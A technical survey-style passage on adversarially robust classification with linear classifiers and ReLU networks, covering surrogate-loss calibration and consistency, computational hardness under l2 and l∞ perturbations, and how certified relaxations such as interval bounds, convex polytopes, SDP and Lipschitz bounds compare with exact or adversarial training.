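Setting λ = 0 gives the hinge loss with its corner moved to ε. With λ > 0, the loss keeps falling beyond ε and becomes negative there. For η = λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, averaging over the random flip gives the following expected losses.

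| Margin under the true label | Hinge with corner at ε | Two-slope loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.32 |

The hinge loss penalises a margin of 1 more heavily than a wrong prediction with margin −0.1. The two-slope loss is the same for every margin from 0.1 upwards. A flipped label pulls the margin down (1 − λ)/λ times as strongly as an unflipped one pushes it up, and when λ = η the unflipped labels are more common by the same ratio, so the two effects cancel.

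The table also shows how a low expected loss limits the robust error. No margin gives an expected loss below 0.32, and w* attains that value on every input. Any margin of 0.05 or less gives at least 0.56. If a classifier's average expected loss is at most 0.012 above 0.32, then at most 0.012/0.24 = 5% of inputs can have true-label margins of 0.05 or less. With flipped labels included, its robust error at radius 0.05 is at most 25%, compared with 20% for w* at radius 0.1.

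The argument requires a slightly smaller radius for the learned classifier than for w*, because a margin just below ε barely increases the loss. The main theorem is stated for the full radius, but the proof covers ε/2, and a remark extends it to (1 − c)ε for any fixed c > 0. Montasser and colleagues set λ slightly above η and minimise the loss by stochastic mirror descent, a version of SGD that can adapt to different norms. The running time is polynomial for every lp norm from l1 to l∞, so l2 and l∞ do not differ in this respect under random flips.

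The flip rates must be equal because if noise flips 40% of the labels in one region and none in another, no single λ balances the two effects everywhere. The more general case of unequal rates, known as Massart noise when every rate is below some limit under 1/2, was left for future work.

### Arbitrary label errors

Without any assumption about the noise, the goal is to achieve a robust error close to the lowest of any halfspace. Even without an adversary, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace whose number of errors is within any constant factor of the minimum.

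Diakonikolas and colleagues extend this hardness result to l∞ perturbations of radius 0.5, for inputs with entries between −1 and 1. They take a dataset that is hard without an adversary, give every input an extra coordinate equal to its label, and add many copies of a positive example with 1 in every original coordinate and 0 in the extra one.

Suppose the absolute weights sum to 1. Ignoring ties, classifying the copies robustly requires the original weights to sum to at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for the extra weight. The extra coordinate then contributes at most 0.5 to any margin, so an example's margin can reach 0.5 only if the original weights classify it correctly. Minimising the number of robust errors on the new data is therefore as hard as minimising the number of ordinary errors on the old data.

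This construction fails if the radius is slightly smaller. At radius 0.45, the extra weight can be 0.55, and an example still passes if the original weights misclassify it by no more than 0.1. This is one reason the learned classifier is evaluated at the smaller radius (1 − ν)ε in the relaxed guarantee described earlier.

Relaxing the radius alone is not enough under l2 perturbations. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) shows this by encoding the problem of finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph. The intended halfspace gives each chosen vertex a weight of 1/√k, and each unconnected pair of vertices contributes an example that discourages choosing both. The margins are of order 1/√k. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of this graph problem, no algorithm that must match the best error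 (α = 1), up to a slack τ for the finite sample, runs in time f(1/ε) · poly(d, 1/τ) for any function f. This holds even when the learned halfspace only has to do well on unperturbed inputs.

The relaxed guarantee therefore also allows more errors than the best halfspace makes, with α above 1.

### Guessing which mistakes to learn from

The algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates w after each mistake, meaning an example on which w has a margin of at most (1 − ν)ε. If some w* has a margin above ε on every example the learner receives, the learner makes at most M mistakes, whatever the order of the examples.

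Some training examples may have labels that even the best halfspace w* gets wrong, and feeding these to the learner would remove the guarantee. The algorithm cannot tell which examples they are, so it guesses:

1. Run the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first, to get w.
2. Find all training examples on which w makes a robust error at radius (1 − ν)ε.
3. Choose one of them at random, add it to the list, and return to step 1.

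Suppose w* makes 40 robust errors on the training set and α = 1.1. As long as w makes more than 44 robust errors, w* gets at most 40 of those examples wrong, so an example chosen at random from them has a chance of more than 1 in 11 of being one that w* gets right. If every chosen example is of this kind, the online learner makes a new mistake each time on data consistent with w*. It can make at most M such mistakes, so the algorithm must reach a w with at most 44 robust errors after at most M choices.

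The chance of M good choices in a row is at least 1/11^M. Repeating the procedure about 11^M times and keeping the best w seen therefore succeeds with constant probability. For general α, the base is α/(α − 1) instead of 11. (The published version tosses a coin in each round to decide whether to stop and return w, which gives a larger base but the same form of running time.)

The norm affects the running time through M, which an argument like the earlier perceptron proof bounds. At each mistake, the margin under w* exceeds the learner's by at least νε. For inputs of Euclidean length at most 1, standard gradient updates keep the total lead of w* to at most √M, so νεM ≤ √M and

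l2:  M ≤ 1/(ν²ε²)

For inputs whose entries lie between −1 and 1, the learner multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. This keeps the lead to at most √(2M ln(2d)), which gives

l∞:  M ≤ 2 ln(2d)/(ν²ε²)

Diakonikolas and colleagues take bounds of the same order from a 2001 paper by Gentile, which also covers the norms between l2 and l∞. With ν and α fixed, the number of repetitions is 2^O(1/ε²) under l2. Under l∞, the exponent has an extra factor of ln d. Since 11^(ln d) is a power of d, the number of repetitions becomes d^O(1/ε²). Each repetition takes polynomial time.

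These numbers are enormous unless ε is large. The table uses the two bounds on M, with d = 1,000 for l∞.

| ε | ν | α | Repetitions, l2 | Repetitions, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10^10,414 | 10^158,310 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10^417 | 10^6,332 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10^120 | 10^1,830 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 65,536 | 10^73 |

At ε = 0.1 neither running time is practical, even when the classifier only has to be robust at half the radius and may make twice as many errors. The l2 algorithm becomes feasible at ε = 0.5, but then the adversary can move an input by half the maximum input length. The table shows worst-case guarantees. The procedure might succeed much sooner on real data, but the paper reports no experiments.

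The 2019 algorithm for l2 computes the directions in which the currently misclassified inputs vary most, guesses the component of w* in those directions, and updates w. The exponent of its running time grows as 1/(α − 1), whereas the newer algorithm's exponent grows only as the logarithm of 1/(α − 1). At α = 1.01, these factors are 100 and about 5.

Accepting many more errors makes learning faster. The perceptron runs in polynomial time and makes at most about 1/ε times as many ordinary errors as the best halfspace makes robust errors. If that halfspace has a robust error of 4% at ε = 0.1, the perceptron is only guaranteed an ordinary error of at most about 40%. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that no polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a halfspace can achieve a constant factor, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. They leave open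 whether a factor of √(1/ε), about 3 in this example, is achievable.

### Is l∞ harder than l2?

The l2 algorithm runs in time proportional to a fixed power of the dimension d, and ε affects only the constant factor. Under l∞, the exponent of d grows as 1/ε². Lower bounds suggest that this difference is inherent in the problem, at least for learners that must output a halfspace.

| | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|
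| Running time of the algorithm | 2^O(1/ε²) · poly(d) | d^O(1/ε²) |
| Lower bound | about 2^(1/ε²), up to lower-order terms in the exponent | no algorithm takes f(1/ε) · d^o(1/ε²) |
| Assumption | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Values of α covered | every constant | every constant below 2 |
| Radius at which the output must do well | 0 or more | slightly below ε |

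The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical conditions, in less than exponential time in the number of variables. Gap-ETH states that exponential time is needed even to distinguish fully satisfiable lists from those in which every assignment violates at least some fixed share of the conditions. Both hypotheses are unproven and stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ.

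For the l∞ bound, Diakonikolas and colleagues encode a puzzle in which k choices are made from long lists. Under Gap-ETH, no algorithm is much faster than trying every combination, which takes about d^k attempts. The intended halfspace gives each chosen option a weight of about 1/k, and the test examples are difficult mainly because they add up these weights with random signs. If the choices are consistent, groups of Δ weights share a sign and the sum is typically about √(Δ/k). If they are inconsistent, every weight has its own sign and the sum is typically about √(1/k). For example, with k = 10,000 and Δ = 4, the two sizes are 0.02 and 0.01. A learner that finds a halfspace with the larger margins can therefore solve the puzzle. Since the margins are of order 1/√k, k is of order 1/ε², and d^k becomes d^(1/ε²).

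Random signs also limit the result to α below 2. The signed sum is negative about half the time, so even the intended halfspace fails at least half of these tests, and no other halfspace can fail more than twice as many. The lower bound requires ν to be a small constant. In July 2020 it was open whether a much faster l∞ algorithm exists for ν = 0.9, or even for a halfspace that only has to do well on unperturbed inputs.

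Comparing l2 with l∞ at the same ε can be misleading, because each theorem requires inputs scaled to the unit ball of its own norm. Images with 784 pixels, each between −1 and 1, already fit the l∞ unit ball, but their Euclidean length can be up to √784 = 28, so the l2 theorem requires dividing them by 28. An ε of 0.1 then corresponds to an l2 radius of 2.8 on the original pixels. This l2 ball contains the whole l∞ box of radius 0.1, so the l2 adversary is stronger at the same ε, and the best halfspace can have a much higher robust error against it. Since the guarantee is relative to that error, the faster l2 algorithm may guarantee less.

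Using the same radius on the original pixels changes the comparison again. An l2 radius of 0.1 becomes ε = 0.1/28 after scaling, so 1/ε² is 78,400 instead of 100. For a fixed radius r on pixels, the l2 running time is 2^O(d/r²), exponential in the number of pixels d, while the l∞ running time is d^O(1/r²), polynomial in d. The claim that l∞ is harder therefore holds when the radius is a fixed fraction of the largest input in each norm, but not when the radius is fixed in the original units.

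### Learners that do not output a halfspace

The lower bounds above apply only to proper learners, which must output a halfspace. An improper learner can output any function, but its errors are still compared with those of the best halfspace. Under l2, the improper learners known by 2019 ran in time 2^Õ(1/ε) times a polynomial in d and 1/τ, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, the main term in the exponent is 10 instead of 100.

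These learners solve a convex problem in a much larger set of features. The number of training examples they need also grows as 2^Õ(1/ε), whereas the algorithms that output a halfspace need on the order of 1/ε² examples for fixed ν and τ. The guarantees for these improper learners cover only errors on unperturbed inputs. The learned function is not linear in the input, so the norm formula no longer gives its worst-case margin, and a low ordinary error does not imply a low robust error. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues described significantly faster improper learning with robust guarantees as the obvious open question.

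## Whether a convex loss leads to few robust errors

Because minimising robust errors directly can take exponential time, people minimise the exact hinge or logistic objective instead. Even at the minimum of that objective, the weights may not be the ones with the fewest robust errors. With two classes, this gap comes from how the loss weighs different examples against each other. The choice of perturbation does not cause it, because the perturbation that lowers the margin most maximises both the loss and the error. In the three-class cross-entropy example, the choice of perturbation did cause a gap.

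### An outlier that reverses the classifier

Suppose nine training points lie at x = 1 with label +1 and one lies at x = 20 with label −1. The classifier has a single weight w and no offset, and ε = 0.5. Any positive w gives one robust error, on the point at x = 20, and any negative w gives nine.

For small weights, the total worst-case hinge loss is

w > 0:  9(1 − 0.5w) + (1 + 20.5w) = 10 + 16w

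w < 0:  9(1 + 1.5|w|) + (1 − 19.5|w|) = 10 − 6|w|

The minimum is at w = −1/19.5 ≈ −0.051, where the outlier's loss reaches zero. The average loss is 0.969, and the classifier gets nine of the ten points wrong. The exact logistic objective has its minimum at about w = −0.031, where the classifier makes the same nine errors. The outlier counts as only one error, but its margin changes 20 times as fast with w as the other margins, so it outweighs the other nine points.

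At ε = 0, the hinge loss still gives w = −0.05 and the same errors, so the adversary doesn't cause them. The adversary does change how far away an outlier must be to cause errors.

| Position of the outlier | Ordinary hinge | Robust errors | Exact hinge, ε = 0.5 | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | w > 0 | 1 | w > 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 9 | w > 0 | 1 | w = 0 | 10 |
| 9 to 14 | w < 0 | 9 | w = 0 | 10 |
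| beyond 14 | w < 0 | 9 | w < 0 | 9 |

The robust errors in both columns are for attacks of radius 0.5, with ties counted as errors. For an outlier between 4 and 9, ordinary training gives a more robust classifier than exact adversarial training.

An offset would prevent the failure here, since a boundary halfway between 1 and 20 classifies all ten points robustly. But the failure returns if we add the mirror image of the data, with nine points at −1 labelled −1 and one at −20 labelled +1. By symmetry the best offset is then zero, so w is again −0.051 and the classifier gets 18 of 20 points wrong, while a positive w without an offset makes two robust errors.

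### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent for a class of classifiers if minimising it also minimises the robust error, whatever the data distribution. More precisely, if the average surrogate loss of a sequence of classifiers in the class approaches its lowest possible value in the class, their robust error must also approach its lowest possible value in the class.

Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input. If an input x has label +1 with probability η, its expected loss is the average of the loss over the two labels, weighted by their probabilities. The loss is calibrated if, for every x and η, a classifier that nearly minimises this expected loss also nearly minimises the robust error at x. Calibration is easier to check because it involves no distribution over inputs.

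When there is no adversary and the classifier is unrestricted, the two properties are equivalent for continuous margin losses, because we can choose the best score at each input separately. The hinge and logistic losses have both properties in that setting. An unrestricted classifier would give x = 1 a positive score and x = 20 a negative one.

The same w determines all of a linear classifier's scores, so they cannot be set separately. A loss can therefore be calibrated for linear classifiers without being consistent for them. The adversary creates a similar dependence even for unrestricted classifiers, because the worst-case loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball around x.

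### The argument against convex losses

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under l2 perturbations. They assume inputs of length at most 1, a w of length exactly 1, no offset and a radius below 1. The argument has four steps:

1. A prediction is robust only if its score is above ε or below −ε. If the score is between these values, the adversary can cause an error whichever label is correct.
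2. Consider an input whose label is +1 half of the time. A score outside the band from −ε to ε gives a robust error of 50%, and a score inside it gives 100%.
3. The average loss at score s is (ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s))/2. If ℓ is calibrated, this average must be strictly higher everywhere in the band than its lowest value outside.
4. If ℓ is convex, the average is convex too, and it is the same at s and −s. Its minimum is therefore at s = 0, in the middle of the band.

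With ε = 0.5, the average logistic loss is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.81 at a score of 1, although only the score of 1 is robust. The average hinge loss is 1 at both scores. The theorem also covers exact adversarial training, because when w has length 1, the worst-case loss is ℓ(m − ε), which is another convex margin loss.

This result also holds without the restriction on the length of w. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove that no worst-case convex loss is calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and can robustly assign either label to any given input. Linear classifiers with an offset and unrestricted weights meet both conditions.

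Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove the same for unrestricted classifiers. They also object to counting a score of zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, the constant zero classifier has a robust error of 100% at an input where both labels are equally likely, yet it minimises every convex loss there, so convex losses would fail even without an adversary. They instead assign a score of zero to class +1, and their result still holds because scores that approach zero can be positive in one part of the ball and negative in another.

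A linear classifier can have an average worst-case hinge loss close to the minimum and still have a high robust error, as an example adapted from *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) shows. In the example, both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius R around the origin, and ε = 2R. Always predicting +1 gives a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible. A classifier with weights u/n, where u is a unit vector, and no offset has an average worst-case hinge loss of 1 + ε/n, which approaches the minimum of 1 as n grows. But its robust error is 100% for every n, because the adversary can move every input across the boundary.

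### How unusual the failures are

That example may seem too artificial to matter, because it leaves no useful classifier to find. Some later work supports this view for unrestricted classifiers. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relates the consistency of convex losses to the adversarial Bayes classifier, which has the lowest robust error among all possible classifiers. For data with a probability density, convex losses are consistent if this classifier is essentially unique, meaning roughly that any two best classifiers differ only where the difference doesn't affect the robust error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) analyses the adversarial Bayes classifier in detail.

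For two equally common Gaussian classes on a line with equal variances, the best classifier is essentially unique when ε is less than half the distance between the means. At larger radii, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are equally good. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls the failures of convex losses "rather atypical". However, there is a distribution whose best classifier is unique without an adversary but not at any positive radius. Finding a general test for uniqueness remains an open problem.

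In the mirrored outlier example, an unrestricted classifier can avoid all robust errors. Meunier and colleagues prove that in such cases every margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary is also consistent with an adversary. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore gives a good classifier if any function is allowed. This guarantee does not extend to linear classifiers, and minimizing the hinge loss over them gives a classifier that makes 18 errors out of 20.

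### Nonconvex losses

The ramp loss min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)) falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin ρ and is constant elsewhere. When an input's two labels are equally likely, its expected loss is 1 at a score of zero and 1/2 at a score of ρ or more, so scores near zero no longer minimise it. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, for unrestricted classifiers, a continuous, nonincreasing loss ℓ that approaches zero at large margins is consistent under attack exactly when this expected loss, (ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s))/2, is below ℓ(0) for some s.

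The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m) fails this test because its average is 1/2 at every score. Shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(m−τ)), with τ > 0, raises the average at scores near zero and makes the loss consistent. Meunier and colleagues had already proved that such shifted losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent.

For linear classifiers, Bao and colleagues show that suitably shifted ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated. In their 2020 paper, they also concluded that these losses are consistent, but they withdrew that claim in a later correction.

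The outlier example shows that calibration is not enough to ensure few robust errors. Dividing the inputs and the radius by 20 puts the points at 0.05 and 1, with ε = 0.025. Requiring w to have length 1 leaves only w = 1 and w = −1. The ramp loss with ρ = 2 meets the calibration condition, but its total is 9 × 0.975 + 1 = 9.775 for w = 1 and 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 for w = −1, so minimising it still selects the classifier that gets nine points wrong.

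Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove that no continuous margin loss is consistent for linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, and neither is the worst-case version of any nonincreasing one. In one of their experiments, the inputs lie on a circle and the labels are noisy in one quadrant. The best classifier has a robust error of 50.0%, while the classifiers that minimise the hinge loss and a calibrated ramp loss each have a robust error of 52.6%.

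This negative result depends on fixing the length of w. If the weights and offset can grow, the worst-case ramp loss is consistent for linear classifiers. It is never below the robust 0-1 loss, and multiplying w and b by a large number brings it as close to that loss as desired. The lowest average ramp loss therefore equals the lowest robust error, which gives

robust error − lowest robust error ≤ ramp loss − lowest ramp loss

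for every linear classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed prove the same inequality for unrestricted classifiers. In the original outlier example with ρ = 1, the average worst-case ramp loss is 0.1 for every w of at least 2, and these weights make only the unavoidable error.

An inequality of this kind that holds for every distribution and every classifier in a class H is called an H-consistency bound. It is more useful than consistency alone because it also applies before training reaches the minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that worst-case convex losses and the worst-case sigmoid loss have no nontrivial H-consistency bounds for linear classes that contain the zero function.

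The inequality for the ramp loss also implies that minimising this loss is as hard as minimising robust errors, because a classifier within 1% of the lowest ramp loss would be within one percentage point of the lowest robust error. Gradient descent can fail even with one weight. For every w below −0.051 in the outlier example, the nine ordinary points have the maximum loss of 1 and the outlier has a loss of 0. The average loss is therefore constant at 0.9 and the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves from a starting point in this region. Starting from the exact hinge solution doesn't help, because that solution lies at the region's edge.

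### When a convex loss is enough

Minimising a convex loss leads to few robust errors if some linear classifier has a robust margin of at least a fixed positive amount on every example. Scaling up that classifier brings the exact hinge loss to zero, so any minimiser of that loss makes no robust errors. Conversely, if the minimum loss is zero, such a classifier exists for the training data.

This guarantee also requires that the length of w can grow. In another experiment by Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, the two classes lie on line segments that a linear classifier can separate with a margin of 0.109, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. With w restricted to length 1, the hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses all lead to robust error rates of 7 to 8%. When the length is unrestricted, the exact hinge loss reaches zero at a w of length 111, which makes no robust errors.

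If the classes are not separable, one can instead limit the label noise. Massart's condition requires the more common label at each input to have a probability of at least (1 + ξ)/2, for some ξ > 0. This rules out the coin-flip inputs in step 2 of the argument. Bao and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for any ξ > 0 and the ordinary logistic loss is calibrated for ξ > tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.5, the more common label must have a probability above 62% for the ordinary logistic loss to be calibrated. For the worst-case logistic loss, the same calculation gives 59%.

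These guarantees allow the training problem to stay convex, but they apply only to one input at a time. The outlier example has no label noise, so it satisfies Massart's condition with ξ = 1, but hinge training still fails on it. Low noise is therefore not enough for hinge training of a linear classifier to succeed unless the data also limit the influence of distant points.

The two-slope loss of Montasser and colleagues is also convex, and it does limit the robust error of the whole classifier. But that guarantee assumes random label flips at a single rate, so it does not cover outliers like the one at x = 20.

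### Evidence from experiments

Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from each other digit and measured robust error at an l2 radius of 0.1. They averaged the results over 50 trials. The table shows four of the nine pairs.

| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
| 0 and 2 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
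| 0 and 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 7 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 30.2% |

Calibration evidently does not predict which loss works best in this experiment. The ramp loss had a lower robust error than the hinge loss on six of the nine pairs, a higher one on two and the same on one. But it is not calibrated, because its shift is 0.5 and the corrected theorem requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 at this radius. The sigmoid loss is calibrated, yet it did worse than the hinge loss on seven pairs.

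In simulations with two Gaussian classes of equal variance, the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust error, although it is not calibrated and the data do not satisfy Massart's condition. Each training step ended by rescaling the weights and offset to a combined length of 1. This keeps nearly all margins on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so training moves w towards the average of yᵢxᵢ, which is the ideal direction for such classes. When Bao and colleagues flipped the labels of positive examples near the boundary, the hinge loss did not reach the lowest robust error, while the ramp and sigmoid losses did. None of these results measures how exact hinge training performs in its usual form, where the weights can grow.

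## How far relaxed training falls short of exact training

The exact formula for two-class linear classifiers makes them a good test case for the relaxations that researchers use on neural networks.

### A box around the ball

Enclosing the l2 ball in a box increases the reduction in margin from ε‖w‖₂ to ε‖w‖₁. The two are equal if only one weight is nonzero. If all d weights have the same absolute value, the box overstates the reduction by a factor of √d, or 28 for 784 inputs. Ordinary norm regularisation also overstates the loss, but it uses the correct norm, ‖w‖₂.

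Training on the box bound is the same as exact l∞ training at the same radius, and it can produce very different weights from exact l2 training. Suppose each of 784 inputs has mean 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, exact l2 hinge training gives all inputs the same nonzero weight at any radius below 2.8, the Euclidean length of the class mean. Box training sets every weight to zero once the radius reaches 0.1. At ε = 0.5, the exact classifier has a robust accuracy of 98.9%, while the box-trained classifier gives the same output for every example.

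Using the box only to check the exact classifier doesn't work either. With w scaled to length 1, the average margin is 2.8, and the box bound subtracts 0.5 × 28 = 14 from it. The check therefore certifies almost no examples, although the classifier is robustly correct on nearly all of them.

Relaxed training can end with a small gap and still produce a worse classifier than exact training, because the relaxation can lead training to weights for which the bound is tight. In the earlier example with one strong input and 400 weak ones, box training at ε = 0.2 uses only the strong input, so the l1 and l2 norms of w are equal and the box bound is exact for the trained classifier. But that classifier's robust error under l2 is 3.6%, compared with 0.4% for the one that exact training finds.

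The gap disappears if the bound keeps the l2 norm through the linear layer. For an l2 adversary, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* gives such a bound, which subtracts ε times the dual norm of the weights that reach the input. This bound equals the exact formula when the classifier has no hidden layer.

A single step along the gradient with l2 length ε is also exact here, unless the loss is flat at the starting point. FGSM instead steps along the sign of the gradient. When scaled to fit inside the l2 ball, this sign step is exact if all weights have the same absolute value, which is also the case where the box relaxation is loosest. If one weight dominates and the other 783 are tiny, the sign step achieves only about 1/28 of the largest possible reduction in the margin.

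### One hidden layer

A hidden layer of ReLUs brings the gap back. Take a classifier with two inputs and the score

c − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

for some constant c, and let an l2 adversary of radius 1 attack a positive example. There are several ways to bound how far the score can fall.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest value of every unit, layer by layer, and assumes that all units in a layer can reach their extremes together. At x = (0, 0), each ReLU can output at most 1, so the interval bound on the fall is 2. The true maximum is √2 ≈ 1.41, because the adversary must split its budget between the two inputs.

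The convex outer polytope replaces each ReLU by a triangle. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 1, its output may take any value that is at least zero, at least the input, and at most the chord (input + 1)/2. A linear function is easy to maximise over this set. Here the fall is largest when the outputs lie on the chords, where it equals 1 + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2. Its maximum over the disc is 1 + √2/2 ≈ 1.71. For deeper networks, *Provable defenses* computes a valid bound with one backward pass through a modified network instead of solving a linear program.

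The semidefinite bound starts by describing the ReLU exactly with the quadratic inequalities z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) ≤ 0, where a is the input and z is the output. It then replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and collects the new variables in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalue. A true solution also gives a matrix of rank 1, and dropping this rank condition makes the problem a semidefinite program (SDP).

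A Lipschitz bound limits how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear layer's limit is its largest singular value, that a ReLU never stretches a change, and that the product of the layers' limits bounds the whole network. In this example the product is 1 × 1 × √2.

| Position of x | True fall | SDP | Polytope | Intervals | Lipschitz |
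|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): both units can switch | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (2, 2): both stay on | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (−2, −2): both stay off | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The polytope's slack comes only from units that the adversary can switch on or off, which researchers call unstable. The Lipschitz bound ignores the position of x, so it misses that units which stay off cannot respond. (Adding the known signs of the units to the SDP would remove its gap in the last row.)

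The differences grow quickly as inputs are added. With 784 inputs, one ReLU for each, and x at the origin, the true fall is 28. The SDP and Lipschitz bounds are still exact, but the polytope bound is 406 and the interval bound is 784. Both loose methods again lose the factor of √d because they bound each unit over a box before they account for the ball.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to speed up verification, which checks a network after training. Standard bound propagation passes linear bounds through the layers. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of those bounds but recomputes their constant terms for the ball, using a formula derived from the SDP that adds one parameter per layer. In the 784-input example, this shrinks the polytope's constant term from 392 to 14 and makes the bound exact. A full SDP takes roughly cubic time in the number of units and becomes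 impractical above about 10,000 units.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, three standard bound-propagation verifiers proved between 2.5% and 6.0% of test images robust under l2. Simply multiplying Lipschitz constants proved 47.5%, and SDP-CROWN proved 63.5%. Because the network was the same, most of the difference comes from how the verifiers handle the l2 ball.

### When the semidefinite bound is exact

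The SDP isn't always exact, even for one ReLU. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies an attack that changes the input to bring the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For one unit with target 1 and a negative starting input a, the SDP finds the smallest such change except when ρ lies between 1/(1 + |a|) and 1.

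For a = −1, the SDP gives the wrong answer when ρ is between 0.5 and 1. At ρ = 0.75, the attack has to raise the input from −1 to 0.25, a change of 1.25, but the SDP gives 1.15. At ρ = 0.4, the SDP gives the correct answer, 1.6.

For a full hidden layer, Zhang proves that the SDP is exact if every entry of the target is positive, ρ is small enough, and the starting point is not too far from the target. The limits on ρ and on this distance depend on the weight matrix. The SDP is also exact in the trivial case where the output is close enough to the target before any attack. With several hidden layers, it is usually loose.

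These conditions don't determine when the SDP is exact for an ordinary attack, which only has to cause a misclassification. Finding such an attack is the limit of Zhang's problem as ρ grows without bound. At a finite ρ, an exact solution gives a real attack, but a smaller one may exist.

### A convex program for the whole network

Training a ReLU network usually remains nonconvex in its weights, even with a convex bound on the inner maximum. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) avoids this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It builds on a result by Pilanci and Ergen, who list every pattern of training examples that a hidden unit could respond to. For a fixed pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights.

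For ordinary training with a convex loss and a penalty on squared weights, the convex program has the same minimum as the network problem if the network is wide enough. A width of n + 1 always suffices for n examples. The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the rank of the data, so Bai and colleagues sample them, which means the program is no longer exact. For 40 points in the plane there are at most 11,239 patterns, and sampling more than 128 barely lowered the loss further.

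Their adversarial version has another source of error. It requires every hidden unit to keep its pattern under all allowed perturbations. In the l2 case, this means that the boundary where a unit switches must stay at least ε away from every training example. The network is then linear throughout each ball, so the formula for linear classifiers gives its worst-case hinge or logistic loss exactly. (The paper derives the l∞ version in full, and its printed cross-entropy objective has the wrong sign in front of the score.)

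The loss is exact for every network the program allows, but the program excludes networks that might be better. For example, if (0, 0) were a training example, the program would exclude the two-unit classifier above at any positive radius. The program's minimum is therefore an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss. This bound gets looser as the radius grows, because larger balls leave less room between them for the units' boundaries.

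### Measured gaps between certified and adversarial training

For larger networks there is no exact solution to compare with, so researchers usually compare certified training, which uses an upper bound, with adversarial training, which uses attacks. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*.

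All methods used the same network on a given dataset, except that one interval method had extra normalisation layers. The errors in the table come from attacking every trained network with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true robust error. Under certified training, examples that are robust but hard to verify don't count as errors, so the differences reflect the networks that training produced.

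| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | Outer polytope | Best of three interval-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2, 0.75 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.25 | 9.2% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 9/255 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 36/255 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 72/255 | 38.6% | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| MNIST, l∞, 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| MNIST, l∞, 0.4 | 32.1% | 80.6% | 10.4% |
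| CIFAR-10, l∞, 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 69.8% | 77.5% | 67.3% |

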